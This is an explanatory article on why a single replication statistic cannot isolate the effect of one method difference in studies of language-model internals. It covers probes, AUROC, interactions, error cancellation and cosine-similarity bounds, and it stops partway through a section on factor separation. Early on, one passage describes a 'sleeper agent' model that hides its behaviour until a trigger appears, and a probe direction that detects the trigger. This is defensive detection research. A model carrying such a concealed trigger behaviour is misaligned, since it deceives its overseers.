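# Confounded comparisons between studies: why one replication statistic cannot measure the effect of any single method difference

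## What is being compared when one study of a model's internals is checked against another?

A confounded comparison is one between two results that differ in several ways at once, so you can't tell from the results alone how much each difference contributed. This is an old problem in statistics, and it is common in research on what happens inside AI language models. A team checking a published finding often changes the method, software and hardware together, then summarises the outcome in a single number. Readers interested in one of those changes may mistake that number for the size of its effect.

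### What a measurement of model internals returns

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers up to that point have added.

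A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labeled activations, such as those from true and false statements, and then use to predict the labels of new ones. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a learned weight and add up the products. Accurate predictions show that the activation contains the information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

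A direction is a vector in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for a property. One simple way to get a direction is to average the activations of examples that have the property, average those of examples that lack it, and subtract the second mean from the first. The survey's example comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who worked with a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. They took activations at the final token of paired prompts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no, and subtracted one mean from the other. They then scored new inputs by projecting their activations onto this direction, and the scores separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that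 a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one (Flach, 2016, *ROC Analysis*). It is 1 for a perfect ranking and one half for an uninformative score.

Other measurements intervene on the model. In ablation, researchers replace a component's activations with a neutral value, such as zero or the average activation, and record how much the behaviour being studied degrades. In activation patching, the replacement usually comes from a second run on an input altered to add or remove a specific piece of information. In both methods, the component's importance score is the model's performance on a chosen metric in the normal run minus its performance with the replacement.

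A study of a model's internals can return a score (the AUROC of a probe), a vector (a direction) or a ranking of components by importance. A second study can be compared with the first on any of these, and agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on another. *Planning or Improvisation* (2026) tried to reproduce, on open models, an earlier finding about how a language model plans a word in advance when it writes poetry. It reproduced the intervention's effect on the output but not the internal features that the original study had described at the line break. The paper concludes that "getting the curve is not the same as getting the circuit" and recommends that reproducibility studies state which of the two they have reproduced.

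### The choices behind one published number

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes to distinguish Python functions with a security flaw from repaired versions of the same functions. For one of the five models, the AUROC was 0.787. This result is a useful example because Wiryadi reports most of the details of how it was produced.

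| Choice | Setting behind the 0.787 |
| --- | --- |
| Model and checkpoint | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned version |
| Prompts | Python functions before and after a security fix, covering four types of flaw |
| Token position | all tokens, combined by taking the maximum |
| Layer | 17 |
| Estimator | linear probe |
| Hyperparameters | regularisation constant of 0.01 |
| Software | Transformers, nnsight, PyTorch, scikit-learn |
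| Hardware | one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory |
| Number format | fp16 |
| Grading rule | AUROC on 152 held-out examples |

Even with a table like this, two teams could both write "Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16" and be working with different vectors from different models. "Llama-3.1-8B" here means the instruction-tuned model, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), a study of how batch size and number format affect probes, uses the base model of the same name. Wiryadi also takes the residual stream as it enters a layer, while Khatri takes it as it leaves one.

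Some of the settings also come from a search. For each model, Wiryadi tried a range of layers, four ways of combining tokens and three regularisation strengths, and kept the combination with the best AUROC in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and scores the rest. The best combination used layer 17 for Llama and layer 7 for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Someone repeating the Llama study could follow the method either by reusing layer 17 or by repeating the search, which might select a different layer.

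Teams also differ in how much they search for good probe settings. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tuned three design choices on one large model, Llama-3.3-70B: the estimator (logistic regression, difference of means or linear discriminant analysis), the layer, and the token positions (the last token, the average over tokens, or all of them). It settled on logistic regression with averaged tokens and used that for every other model, tuning only the layer. Wiryadi chose the layer, token pooling and regularisation anew for each model. Comparing the two papers' probes on a model that both used therefore also means comparing two search procedures.

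The choice of metric also affects the comparison. On the same held-out examples, Wiryadi's Llama probe has an AUROC of 0.787 and an accuracy of 0.717 at a threshold of 0.5. These metrics measure different properties of the same scores, so a later study that reported only accuracy would look worse for reasons unrelated to the model.

Papers often omit these settings. *Planning or Improvisation* reports that the original study gave no steering strengths (how hard the experimenters pushed on the activations) or baseline probabilities, and that its figures were interactive rather than numeric. The replicators had to reverse-engineer the missing parameters. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the field. They say that many techniques involve substantial hyperparameter choices and give results that vary a lot with seemingly irrelevant factors, while papers often underreport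 reproducibility.

### Rerunning, reimplementing, and testing the claim another way

Researchers use "replication" for several activities that differ greatly in how much of the original study they keep fixed. FORRT's *Understanding Reproductions and Replications*, a chapter in an open-science handbook written mainly for psychologists, uses "reproduction" for work on the same data and "replication" for work on new data. It warns that other fields, including computational science, may swap the two terms, so it is safer to describe what the second team did than to rely on either word.

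The closest repetition is to rerun the original code on the original data, which FORRT calls a numerical reproduction. Its handbook notes that this is the only kind of repetition that holds the analysis fixed. An experiment described in the handbook shows how much this matters. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 (1 means no difference), and 20 teams found a significant positive effect while 9 did not. In studies of model internals, even a rerun can differ from the original in its computing setup, since the second team may have another GPU or a newer version of a library.

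The next kind of check is reimplementation, in which the second team writes its own code from the description in the paper. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to repeat highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, with at most 40 hours of work on each. They note that when the original team shares only the paper and the data, the code, supporting software and hardware all differ from the original, and the second team must fill gaps in the description with assumptions. Reimplementation therefore introduces several differences that nobody intended. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven articles with shared code and data, and five of the fifteen with shared data only. That gap partly reflects the effort required rather than disagreement between results, because five of the fifteen never yielded a result to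 compare.

Another kind of comparison is conceptual replication, which tests the same claim by other means. In research on training, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) re-tested earlier findings about training data inside a single new training run. Exact replication was impossible because the run used a newer model architecture than the original papers, so the aim was to assess whether the findings held, reusing published code and datasets where possible. Surviving such a test is good evidence that a finding doesn't depend on one lab's set-up, but a failure could have many causes.

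In what FORRT calls a robustness reproduction, researchers keep the data and deliberately change the analysis to see whether the result changes. The same kinds of changes happen unintentionally in a reimplementation, but in a robustness reproduction the researchers know which changes they made and can make them one at a time.

The result of any kind of repetition is usually reported as a replication statistic, a single number for how far the second study agrees with the first. For scores this is typically a difference, or a correlation if there are many scores. For directions it is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Rankings are compared by rank correlation or by overlap between the top entries, and individual yes-or-no verdicts by agreement rate. Some papers report only whether the replication "succeeded". Gundersen and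 colleagues grade each experiment as identical, consistent (the numbers differ but lead to the same conclusion) or failed. FORRT's *Discussion*, a later chapter of the handbook, lists some fifty criteria for replication success and notes that there is no strong consensus.

### Two studies that disagree by 0.06

In an invented example, study A trains a probe to detect false statements and reports an AUROC of 0.80, which means that in about 80 of 100 random pairs of a false and a true statement, the probe gives the false one the higher score. Study B checks this result on the same model, with the same prompts, token position and test examples, and reports 0.74. But study B used a different estimator, took activations from a different layer and ran the model with 16 bits per number instead of 32.

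| | Study A | Study B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimator | logistic regression | difference of means |
| Layer | 16 | 20 |
| Precision | fp32 | bf16 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.74 |

A gap of this size is not unusual. With the same model, layer and pooling, Wiryadi's Llama probe has an AUROC of 0.846 in cross-validation and 0.787 on the held-out examples.

In the statistical theory of experiments, each respect in which two studies can differ is a *factor*, and the value it takes in a given run is its *setting*. A *cell* is one combination of settings at which the quantity of interest can be measured. The three factors here are estimator, layer and precision, with two settings each, which makes eight possible cells. Studies A and B are two of these cells, and nobody has run the other six.

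The 0.06 is the *combined difference*, the difference in result between two studies that differ in several factors. A *single-factor effect* is the change in result when only one factor changes. Measuring this effect for precision would require rerunning study A in bf16, still with logistic regression at layer 16, and taking the difference between the new result and the original.

The effect of one method difference may depend on the other settings. Suppose that going from fp32 to bf16 lowered the AUROC by 0.01 with logistic regression and by 0.03 with difference of means, at the same layer. The *interaction* between two factors is the amount by which the effect of one changes with the setting of the other. Here it would be 0.02.

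When factors always change together in the data, we can estimate only their combined effect, and statisticians call their individual effects *confounded*, or aliased. For example, Khatri wanted to compare number formats on a single type of GPU, but the two larger models didn't fit in its memory at 32 bits, so Khatri ran them at 32 bits on a bigger GPU. For these models, every comparison between 32 and 16 bits is therefore also a comparison between two GPUs, and Khatri doesn't use these comparisons to make claims about precision alone.

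Finally, results can disagree even when nobody has changed anything on purpose. The *noise floor* is the disagreement between repeated runs of the same cell. It can be zero, as when Khatri repeated an entire sweep of probe training, with 7,776 results, and got exactly the same accuracy every time. That sweep used a fixed random seed and activations already saved to disk, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with a new seed. The noise floor for the invented pair of studies is unknown.

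Suppose a reader of studies A and B plans to run a probe in bf16 to save memory and wants to know how much that will lower the result. Study B used bf16, and its result was 0.06 lower than study A's, so the reader needs to know how much of that difference is due to precision.

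## Why can one difference not be divided among several causes?

Measuring the effect of bf16 requires repeating study A in bf16, which nobody has done. The AUROC of that run could be anything from 0 to 1 without contradicting either study.

### One equation, seven unknown effects

Take study A's settings as the starting point. We can write the AUROC of any cell as a baseline, plus one effect for each factor that has changed, plus interactions between the changed factors, plus noise. Call the baseline *b* and the single-factor effects of estimator, layer and precision *e*, *l* and *p*. Let *I* stand for the interactions added together. There are four of them, one for each pair of factors and one that appears only when all three change. Then:

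Study A: 0.80 = *b* + noise in A

Study B: 0.74 = *b* + *e* + *l* + *p* + *I* + noise in B

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the baseline:

−0.06 = *e* + *l* + *p* + *I* + (noise in B − noise in A)

This single equation has seven unknown effects, and the reader wants only one of them, *p*. Even if we assume that there is no noise and that all the interactions are zero, three unknowns remain, and infinitely many combinations of them add up to −0.06. Here are three such combinations, with the AUROC that each implies for study A's probe rerun in bf16.

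| Possible explanation | Estimator | Layer | Precision | Total | Study A in bf16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimator did everything | −0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.80 |
| Equal shares | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Layer partly offset estimator | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.79 |

All three fit the two studies perfectly. Precision accounts for none, a third or a sixth of the gap, depending on which is true.

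When two studies differ in *k* factors, the difference between their results combines 2^*k* − 1 effects, counting interactions. Wiryadi's probe result depended on ten listed choices, so if a second study changed all ten, there would be 1,023 effects to estimate from one difference. Most of those effects are presumably tiny, but we can't tell which ones from the two results.

### More data from the same two cells

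Both teams could collect more data by using more test statements or repeating the training with more random seeds. This would reduce noise, which matters because the difference between two noisy results is noisier than either result. Hedges and Schauer (2019), in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*, showed that a test of whether two studies found the same effect has less statistical power (a lower chance of detecting a real difference) than either study had to detect its own effect. They concluded that a single replication usually can't settle whether a result replicates unless both studies have unusually high power, such as 98%.

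Their test statistic, *Q*, is the squared difference between the two results divided by the sum of their error variances. If studies A and B each have a standard error of 0.02, and the errors are independent, *Q* is 0.0036 / 0.0008 = 4.5, just above 3.84, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level. With a hundred times as much data, the standard errors would fall to 0.002, and if the gap stayed at 0.06, *Q* would rise to 450. That would be very strong evidence that the two cells differ. But every row of the table predicts a gap of exactly 0.06, so the extra data would support all of them equally, and we would learn nothing more about precision.

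Computing more metrics doesn't help either. Suppose the teams also report accuracy, and study B's is 0.03 lower. That adds a second equation but seven new unknowns, because a change that lowers AUROC by 0.02 might lower accuracy by a different amount. Ten metrics would give ten equations and seventy unknowns. Reporting each prompt separately has the same problem.

Metrics that one of the factors can't affect are a partial exception. For example, the average length of the activation vectors is fixed before anyone trains a probe, so a difference in length between the studies can't be due to the estimator. We can rule out the estimator only because we know the order in which the teams compute things, and doing so for vector length doesn't explain the difference in AUROC, which the reader asked about.

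A run in a new cell would help. If someone reruns study A in bf16 and gets 0.79, with little noise, then *p* is about −0.01 and the first two rows of the table are wrong. The remaining −0.05 is still the joint result of the estimator, the layer and the interactions. Separating all seven effects requires all eight cells, or only four if the team assumes there are no interactions.

Outside knowledge can also help separate the causes. If earlier experiments on similar probes found that precision never changed AUROC by more than 0.001, we could treat *p* as close to zero here, provided those findings carry over to this model and this probe.

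### When should two studies agree?

Researchers in education and political science have formalized this problem for experiments on people. In *A Causal Replication Framework for Designing and Assessing Replication Efforts*, Steiner, Wong and Anglin (2019) treat replication as a test of whether separate studies find the same causal effect, within sampling error. They start from the *estimand*, the true but unknown effect that a study is designed to measure. It is often an average treatment effect, the average of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. An estimand also specifies the outcome, the population and the setting.

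They then list five assumptions under which two studies should agree. The right-hand column below, which is not from their paper, gives the equivalent assumptions for probing studies.

| Assumption | What it requires | How a probing study could break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable treatment and outcome | Both studies compare the same conditions and measure the outcome in the same way | One team reports AUROC and the other accuracy |
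| Same estimand | Both aim at the same quantity, for the same population and setting | The teams probe different layers |
| Identification | Each design isolates the effect from other influences | In one dataset, the false statements are also longer |
| Unbiased estimation | Neither analysis systematically over- or understates the effect | One team picks its layer using the test examples |
| Correct reporting | Both papers describe accurately what was done and found | A paper gives the wrong model version |

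If all five assumptions hold, the studies will agree apart from sampling error. If they disagree by more than that, at least one assumption has failed, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. It can also be unclear how to classify a method difference, because that depends on what the study was about. Switching from logistic regression to difference of means changes the estimand if the study was about logistic regression probes, but changes only the estimation if the study was about whether any linear probe can find the property.

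Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) randomly assigned students to one of two studies. In one, the researchers also randomly assigned them to mathematics or vocabulary training, and in the other the students chose. Everyone trained at the same time and place and took the same tests, so any difference between the studies' estimated effects would have pointed to self-selection. After statistical adjustment, the two studies agreed.

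The other example is Many Labs, a 2014 project in which 36 teams tried to replicate 13 well-known effects in psychology. It was meant to vary the people and places while keeping the procedures close to the originals. But the original studies used pencil and paper, and the new ones ran online. Each new participant was also tested on all 13 effects, whereas the original participants were tested on only one. Ten of the 13 effects replicated, judging by direction and statistical significance. Steiner and colleagues note that where results did vary, the source of the variation is hard to interpret.

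Wong, Anglin and Steiner (2021), in *Design-Based Approaches to Causal Replication Studies*, conclude that planned variations are easiest to interpret when limited to one or two factors. They count a failed replication as a scientific success if the design identifies the factor responsible.

Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, ask a narrower question: when does comparing two studies tell us about external validity, meaning whether an effect holds in other settings? They describe a study by its setting and its research design. The design consists of a measurement strategy and a contrast, which is the pair of conditions being compared. Two studies are *harmonised* if they have the same measurement strategy and the same contrast. The difference between two estimates then has three parts:

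difference = statistical discrepancy + target discrepancy + artifactual discrepancy

The statistical discrepancy is random error. The target discrepancy is the change in the true effect when the same design moves to a new setting, and the artifactual discrepancy is the change when the design differs within one setting. (The article prints a minus sign before the last term, but its own definitions give a plus.)

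In their supplement, Slough and Tyson work through a toy model in which voters re-elect a politician if they see a sign of hard work. Suppose the sign is right 80% of the time. A training scheme that gets politicians to work hard raises the re-election rate from 20% to 80%, an effect of 60 points. A weaker scheme that doesn't change their behaviour has no effect. Two studies in the same place, one of each scheme, would have an artifactual discrepancy of 60 points, even though nothing about the voters or politicians differed. If both studies used the strong scheme, but the sign was right 90% of the time in one place, the effect there would be 80 points, and the 20-point difference between the studies would be a target discrepancy.

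They prove that, apart from coincidences rare enough to ignore mathematically, two studies have the same true effect only if they are both harmonised and conducted in settings where the effect is the same. Similarly, for studies that compare only the direction of an effect, if the effect has the same sign in every setting, harmonisation guarantees that the studies' true effects share a sign. So a test on the difference between two estimates can check external validity if the studies are harmonised, or harmonisation if external validity holds, but it can't check both at once. Adding more studies that aren't harmonised reduces random error but doesn't fix this problem. It can add conditions under which the signs disagree because of design, but it can't remove any.

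The proof assumes that nearly any small change in design changes the effect. That is plausible for the dose of a drug, but less so for a probing study, where many of the choices are discrete and some, such as moving to another GPU, may change nothing. Slough and Tyson allow for this by counting two methods as harmonised if the differences between them do not change the effect. But finding out whether that is true of two probing methods usually means changing one factor at a time and measuring the effect.

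Their three-part split also doesn't separate the effects of estimator, layer and precision, which the reader of studies A and B needs. Both studies used the same model, prompts and test examples. If we treat those as the setting, the target discrepancy is zero and the whole 0.06 is artifactual, apart from noise. The artifactual term combines the effects of all three method differences.

### Blaming the mismatch

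Two studies always differ somehow, so anyone who dislikes a failed replication can find a difference to blame. Psychologists call such a difference a hidden moderator if nobody had recognised that it mattered. In the glossary entry *Hidden Moderators*, Al-Hoorie remarks that people sometimes use the idea to explain failures away. Zwaan (2015), in *The Dripping Stone Fallacy*, objected that critics bring up hidden moderators only after a replication has failed. Such a critic assigns the whole −0.06 in the equation to one factor and zero to everything else, which always fits but would fit just as well with a different factor.

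Colaço, Bickle and Walters (2022), in *When should researchers cite study differences in response to a failure to replicate?*, examined a US programme that tried to replicate studies of spinal cord injury. Only two of its 12 attempts succeeded. The programme's final report listed 11 possible reasons for the failures, six of which were differences between the studies.

One replication did not reproduce the nerve growth that an earlier team had seen in rats given inosine. The replicators had bought the same strain of rat from the same supplier, but suggested that the strain might have changed genetically in the 12 years between the studies. The original lead researcher suggested differences in how the rats were reared and how the nerve fibres were labelled, without evidence that either explained the different results.

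Another case shows that a difference in method can be the true cause of a failed replication. One team found that the drug glibenclamide limited bleeding in the injured spinal cords of rats, but the replicators at first saw no benefit. After long discussions, the two teams realised that the first team had struck the cord at an angle of about 5°, while the replicators had struck it straight on. When the replicators matched the angle, the drug worked.

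Colaço and colleagues would still call the first attempt a failure to replicate. In their account, a good mismatch explanation must cite a difference that is both a *difference maker*, meaning that changing it changes the outcome, and *relevant*, meaning that it takes the second study outside the scope of the original claim. The angle was a difference maker but not relevant, because the original team had assumed that any one-sided injury would give the same result and hoped to treat human patients, who are injured at all sorts of angles. Discovering that the angle matters is useful, but it means the original claim was too broad.

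Other mismatch explanations fail when tested. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) retested ten findings from an earlier replication project. The original researchers had raised concerns about the replication designs in advance, and critics blamed those designs after only one of the ten findings replicated with statistical significance. The *Many Labs 5* team revised the protocols, put them through peer review and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, against 0.37 in the original studies. The disputed features changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one, but it did test the critics' explanation that the features together had caused the failures.

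A mismatch explanation is testable only if it specifies which factors are responsible and predicts what will happen when only those change. "Precision caused the gap between A and B" predicts that study A rerun in bf16 will score about 0.74. If the factors don't interact, it also predicts that study B rerun in fp32 will score about 0.80. A score of 0.79 for study A in bf16 would refute the explanation, as long as the noise floor is well below 0.05. Testing both predictions takes two extra model runs, which cost much less than repeating an animal study with another colony of rats.

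It is best to decide which method differences are relevant before the replication starts. Colaço and colleagues suggest that replicators first show their protocol to the original researchers and agree with them on which differences the claim should hold despite. If study A's claim was only that logistic regression at layer 16 detects false statements, study B tested a different claim. If the claim was that linear probes detect them about equally well across the model's middle layers, a drop to 0.74 is evidence against it, whether the estimator or the layer caused the drop.

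## When does the combined difference overstate or understate a single cause?

If we ignore noise and interactions, the gap of −0.06 between studies A and B is the sum of the separate effects of estimator, layer and precision. Each effect can be positive or negative, and the signs largely determine whether the gap is bigger or smaller than the effect of bf16 precision alone.

### Effects that add up and effects that cancel

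Suppose only the estimator and the precision differ. If both changes lower the AUROC, the combined difference is larger than either effect. If one lowers it and the other raises it, the combined difference is smaller than the larger effect, and it is smaller than both effects when the larger one is less than twice the smaller one.

| Estimator | Precision | Combined difference | Error from reading it as the effect of precision |
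| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 | three times too large |
| −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.06 | three times too large, with the wrong sign |
| −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.01 | four times too small, with the wrong sign |
| −0.03 | +0.03 | 0 | a real effect looks like none |

With three or more factors, the total can be larger in size than any single effect even when the signs are mixed. For example, effects of −0.05, −0.04 and +0.01 add up to −0.08.

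The last row of the table shows that two studies can agree even when the differences between their methods matter. Suppose a team changes both the estimator and the precision, gets 0.80 just as study A did, and concludes that neither choice matters. Another team then adopts bf16 but keeps study A's logistic regression, and gets 0.83. The first team's result showed only that the two effects added up to about zero. That is still some evidence that both effects are small, since large effects produce agreement only if they happen to nearly cancel. But when studies differ in many small ways, cancellation is quite common.

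### Ten small errors in a physics laboratory

Physicists had this problem with physical constants. When two laboratories measured the same constant, their results usually differed by a large multiple of the error that either had estimated. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden (1961), a statistical consultant at the US National Bureau of Standards, thought that the disagreements came from many small errors built into each laboratory's equipment. For example, a coil's resistance or a chamber's temperature always differs slightly from its assumed value. Repeating the measurement with the same equipment doesn't reveal such errors, because they are the same every time.

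In one of Youden's examples, experimenters measured the acceleration due to gravity 32 times with one measuring rule and 32 times with another. The two averages differed by 1.5 milligals (about 1.5 parts per million), while the standard deviation within each set was below 1 milligal. Youden took this as clear evidence that the choice of rule mattered. But one set is labeled August 1958 and the other December 1959, so anything else that changed in those sixteen months is confounded with the rule.

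Youden then imagined a laboratory with ten such errors, each of size one unit and equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of signs.

| Size of the net error | Number of sign patterns | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 252 | 24.6% |
| 2 | 420 | 41.0% |
| 4 | 240 | 23.4% |
| 6 | 90 | 8.8% |
| 8 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2% |

The errors cancel exactly in about a quarter of the patterns. The net error is at least four units in 352 patterns (about a third) and at least six units in 112 (about one in nine). A second laboratory has ten errors of its own, so the difference between the two results combines twenty errors. By the same counting, the laboratories would agree exactly about 18% of the time and differ by ten units or more about 4% of the time. The results can therefore differ by ten times the size of any individual error even if neither laboratory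 made a large mistake.

The table also applies to two probing studies that differ in ten ways, if each difference moves the AUROC up or down by 0.01. About one such pair in nine would be at least 0.06 apart, like studies A and B. No single difference would explain that gap, because each one moved the AUROC by only 0.01. About one pair in four would have the same AUROC, even though every difference had an effect.

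Youden made all the errors the same size for simplicity, and noted that unequal errors with the same average size give nearly the same result. Random signs are harder to justify for probes, because researchers often search for the best-scoring settings before publishing, as Wiryadi did. Changing one of the settings chosen by such a search will usually lower the score. A second team that changed ten tuned settings, each worth about 0.01, might therefore see a drop close to 0.10. If the signs were random, all ten effects would be negative only once in 1,024 times. So when the original study tuned its settings heavily and the replication didn't, the combined difference is especially likely to overstate the effect of each cause.

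### The root-sum-of-squares rule

Scientists often combine errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For ten errors of one unit, this gives √10, or about 3.2 units. That is a typical size for the net error in Youden's table, in the sense that the squared net error, averaged over all 1,024 patterns, is exactly 10. No single pattern has a net error of 3.2, because the possible sizes are all even numbers.

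The root-sum-of-squares rule is meant for uncertainties, which describe how widely an unknown error might vary. JCGM (2008), the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, states that "standard uncertainties are not errors". Once two teams have run their studies, the effects of their method differences are fixed numbers, which add with their signs. A team that knows the sizes of the effects but not their directions can use the rule to predict roughly how far apart two studies will be. If the sizes are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule gives 0.037, while the actual gap would be 0, 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06, depending on the signs.

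Even for uncertainties, the rule holds only if the errors are uncorrelated and the result responds to each one roughly linearly. For a sum of two quantities with uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, the general formula is

*u*² = *u*₁² + *u*₂² + 2*r* *u*₁*u*₂

where *r* is the correlation between the errors. The root-sum-of-squares rule drops the last term. JCGM illustrates the danger with ten resistors connected in series. A laboratory has calibrated all of them against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. If the standard is off, all ten are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Root-sum-of-squares would give only 0.32 ohm. The tuned probe is similar, because the search gives the effects a common sign.

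We also can't run the rule backwards to isolate one cause. Suppose the estimator lowered study B's AUROC by 0.03 and the layer lowered it by 0.02. Without interactions or noise, subtracting these from the total drop of 0.06 leaves a drop of 0.01 for precision. Subtracting squares instead gives √(0.06² − 0.03² − 0.02²), or about 0.048, which is nearly five times as large.

### When the result is a direction

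A change in a score can only go up or down, but a direction can move in thousands of ways. Say a team computes the difference between two class means at one layer, and then repeats this with a new prompt template and a new number format. Let **u** be the shift that the template causes and **v** the shift that the format causes. If the shifts simply add, the squared length of the total shift is

‖**u** + **v**‖² = ‖**u**‖² + ‖**v**‖² + 2 **u**·**v**

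The last term contains the dot product, which you get by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. It plays the same role as the correlation term in the formula for uncertainties. It is positive if the shifts point roughly the same way, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they oppose each other. Shifts of length 3 and 4 can therefore combine into a shift of any length from 1, if they point in exactly opposite directions, to 7, if they point in the same direction. If they are perpendicular, the combined length is 5.

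Cosine similarity ignores length and depends only on the angle between two vectors. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, worked out what we can infer about the similarity of two vectors when we know how similar each is to a third. Call the original direction **x**, the direction after the first change **z**, and the direction after both changes **y**. The angle between **x** and **y** can't be larger than the sum of the angles of the two steps, or smaller than their difference. In terms of cosine similarities, this means that

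cos(**x**, **y**) = cos(**x**, **z**) × cos(**z**, **y**), give or take at most √((1 − cos²(**x**, **z**)) × (1 − cos²(**z**, **y**)))

If each step leaves a cosine similarity of 0.98, which is a turn of about 11.5 degrees, the product is 0.96 and the margin is 0.04. Two turns in the same direction add up to about 23 degrees, but if the second turn reverses the first, the total is zero.

| Second change compared with the first | Total of shifts of length 3 and 4 | Cosine similarity after two steps of 0.98 |
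| --- | --- | --- |
| Same way | 7 | 0.92 |
| Perpendicular | 5 | 0.96 |
| Opposite way | 1 | 1.00 |

When two method changes are unrelated, it is reasonable to guess at first that the shifts they cause are perpendicular, because two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the length of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But the shifts that method changes cause are not random vectors. If study A's direction partly reflects the length of the statements, a new template and a new estimator might both reduce that influence, which would move the direction the same way.

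Losses in cosine similarity also don't add up like losses in AUROC. Each step above lowers the similarity by 0.02, but two steps in the same direction lower it by 0.08, twice the sum of the separate losses. The angles add, and the cosine falls faster as the angle grows. Ten perpendicular steps of 0.98 would leave a similarity of 0.82, while ten steps in the same direction would turn the vector by 115 degrees and leave a similarity of −0.42.

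This makes it hard to infer the effect of one method difference from a published similarity. If two studies' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and we know that changing the template accounts for one step with a similarity of 0.98, the similarity for the remaining step could be anything from 0.89 to 0.997. We could calculate it exactly if we had the vectors, including the one after the first step.

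### When one change alters the effect of another

Youden's model has no interactions. Youden justified this by saying that the changes were small, so swapping a rule for an almost identical one should have nearly the same effect whatever the other conditions. In biology and chemistry, experimenters make major changes, and those do interact. Going from 32 to 16 bits might count as a small change, but replacing the estimator or moving four layers up the model probably doesn't.

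Here is another invented example, with only two factors and all four cells filled in. The entries are AUROCs.

| | fp32 | bf16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original method | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| New method | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Changing only the method costs 0.04, and changing only the precision costs 0.01. If the effects were additive, changing both would cost 0.05 and give 0.75. The actual result is 0.70, so the interaction is −0.05:

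0.70 − 0.76 − 0.79 + 0.80 = −0.05

Attributing the entire combined difference of −0.10 to bf16 would overstate bf16's effect tenfold for users of the original method and by two-thirds for users of the new one.

Interactions between method and precision can happen because some calculations are much more sensitive to rounding than others. Schubert warns about one case, called catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting nearly equal numbers destroys most of the accurate digits. Consider the squared distance between 1 and 1.03125. We can subtract first and then square, or we can expand the square:

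Subtract first: (1.03125 − 1)² = 0.00098

Expand: 1² + 1.03125² − 2 × 1 × 1.03125 = 0.00098

In fp32 the two formulas agree. Now suppose the computer rounds every step to bf16, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. The first formula still gives 0.00098. In the second, 1.03125² is about 1.0635, which rounds to 1.0625, so the result is 1 + 1.0625 − 2.0625 = 0. Changing only the formula or only the precision has no effect, but changing both turns 0.00098 into 0. Real software often keeps extra digits in intermediate steps, which reduces the problem. Still, the combined difference can be nonzero even when each single-factor effect is zero.

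Interactions can also make the combined difference smaller in size than the sum of the separate effects, even when both effects are negative. Suppose a probe relies on a cue in the prompt that either a new template or a new layer would remove. Each change alone might lower the AUROC by 0.05, and making both might still lower it by only 0.05, because either change is enough to remove the cue.

### Dividing up the interaction

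A team can break down the drop from 0.80 to 0.70 by changing one factor at a time. With two factors this takes one bridging run, and the breakdown depends on which factor the team changes first. If it changes the precision first, the statistic goes from 0.80 to 0.79 and then to 0.70, so the team reports −0.01 for precision and −0.09 for method. If it changes the method first, the statistic goes from 0.80 to 0.76 and then to 0.70, so the team reports −0.04 for method and −0.06 for precision. Both breakdowns add up to −0.10 and neither contains an error, but their estimates for bf16 differ by a factor of six.

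Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they try to explain a change in a simulated climate. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, use the example of the Pliocene, about three million years ago, when the oceans were roughly 2.5 to 3.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. How much of the warming is attributed to higher carbon dioxide and how much to smaller ice sheets generally depends on which is changed first in the simulations.

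Stein and Alpert proposed a solution for such simulations in 1993, which they called factor separation. Write *T*₀₀ for the result with neither factor changed, *T*₁₀ and *T*₀₁ for the results with only the first or only the second changed, and *T*₁₁ for the result with both changed. Their method splits the total into three parts:

First factor: *T*₁₀ − *T*₀₀

Second factor: *T*₀₁ − *T*₀₀

Interaction ("synergy"): *T*₁₁ − *T*₁₀ − *T*₀₁ + *T*₀₀

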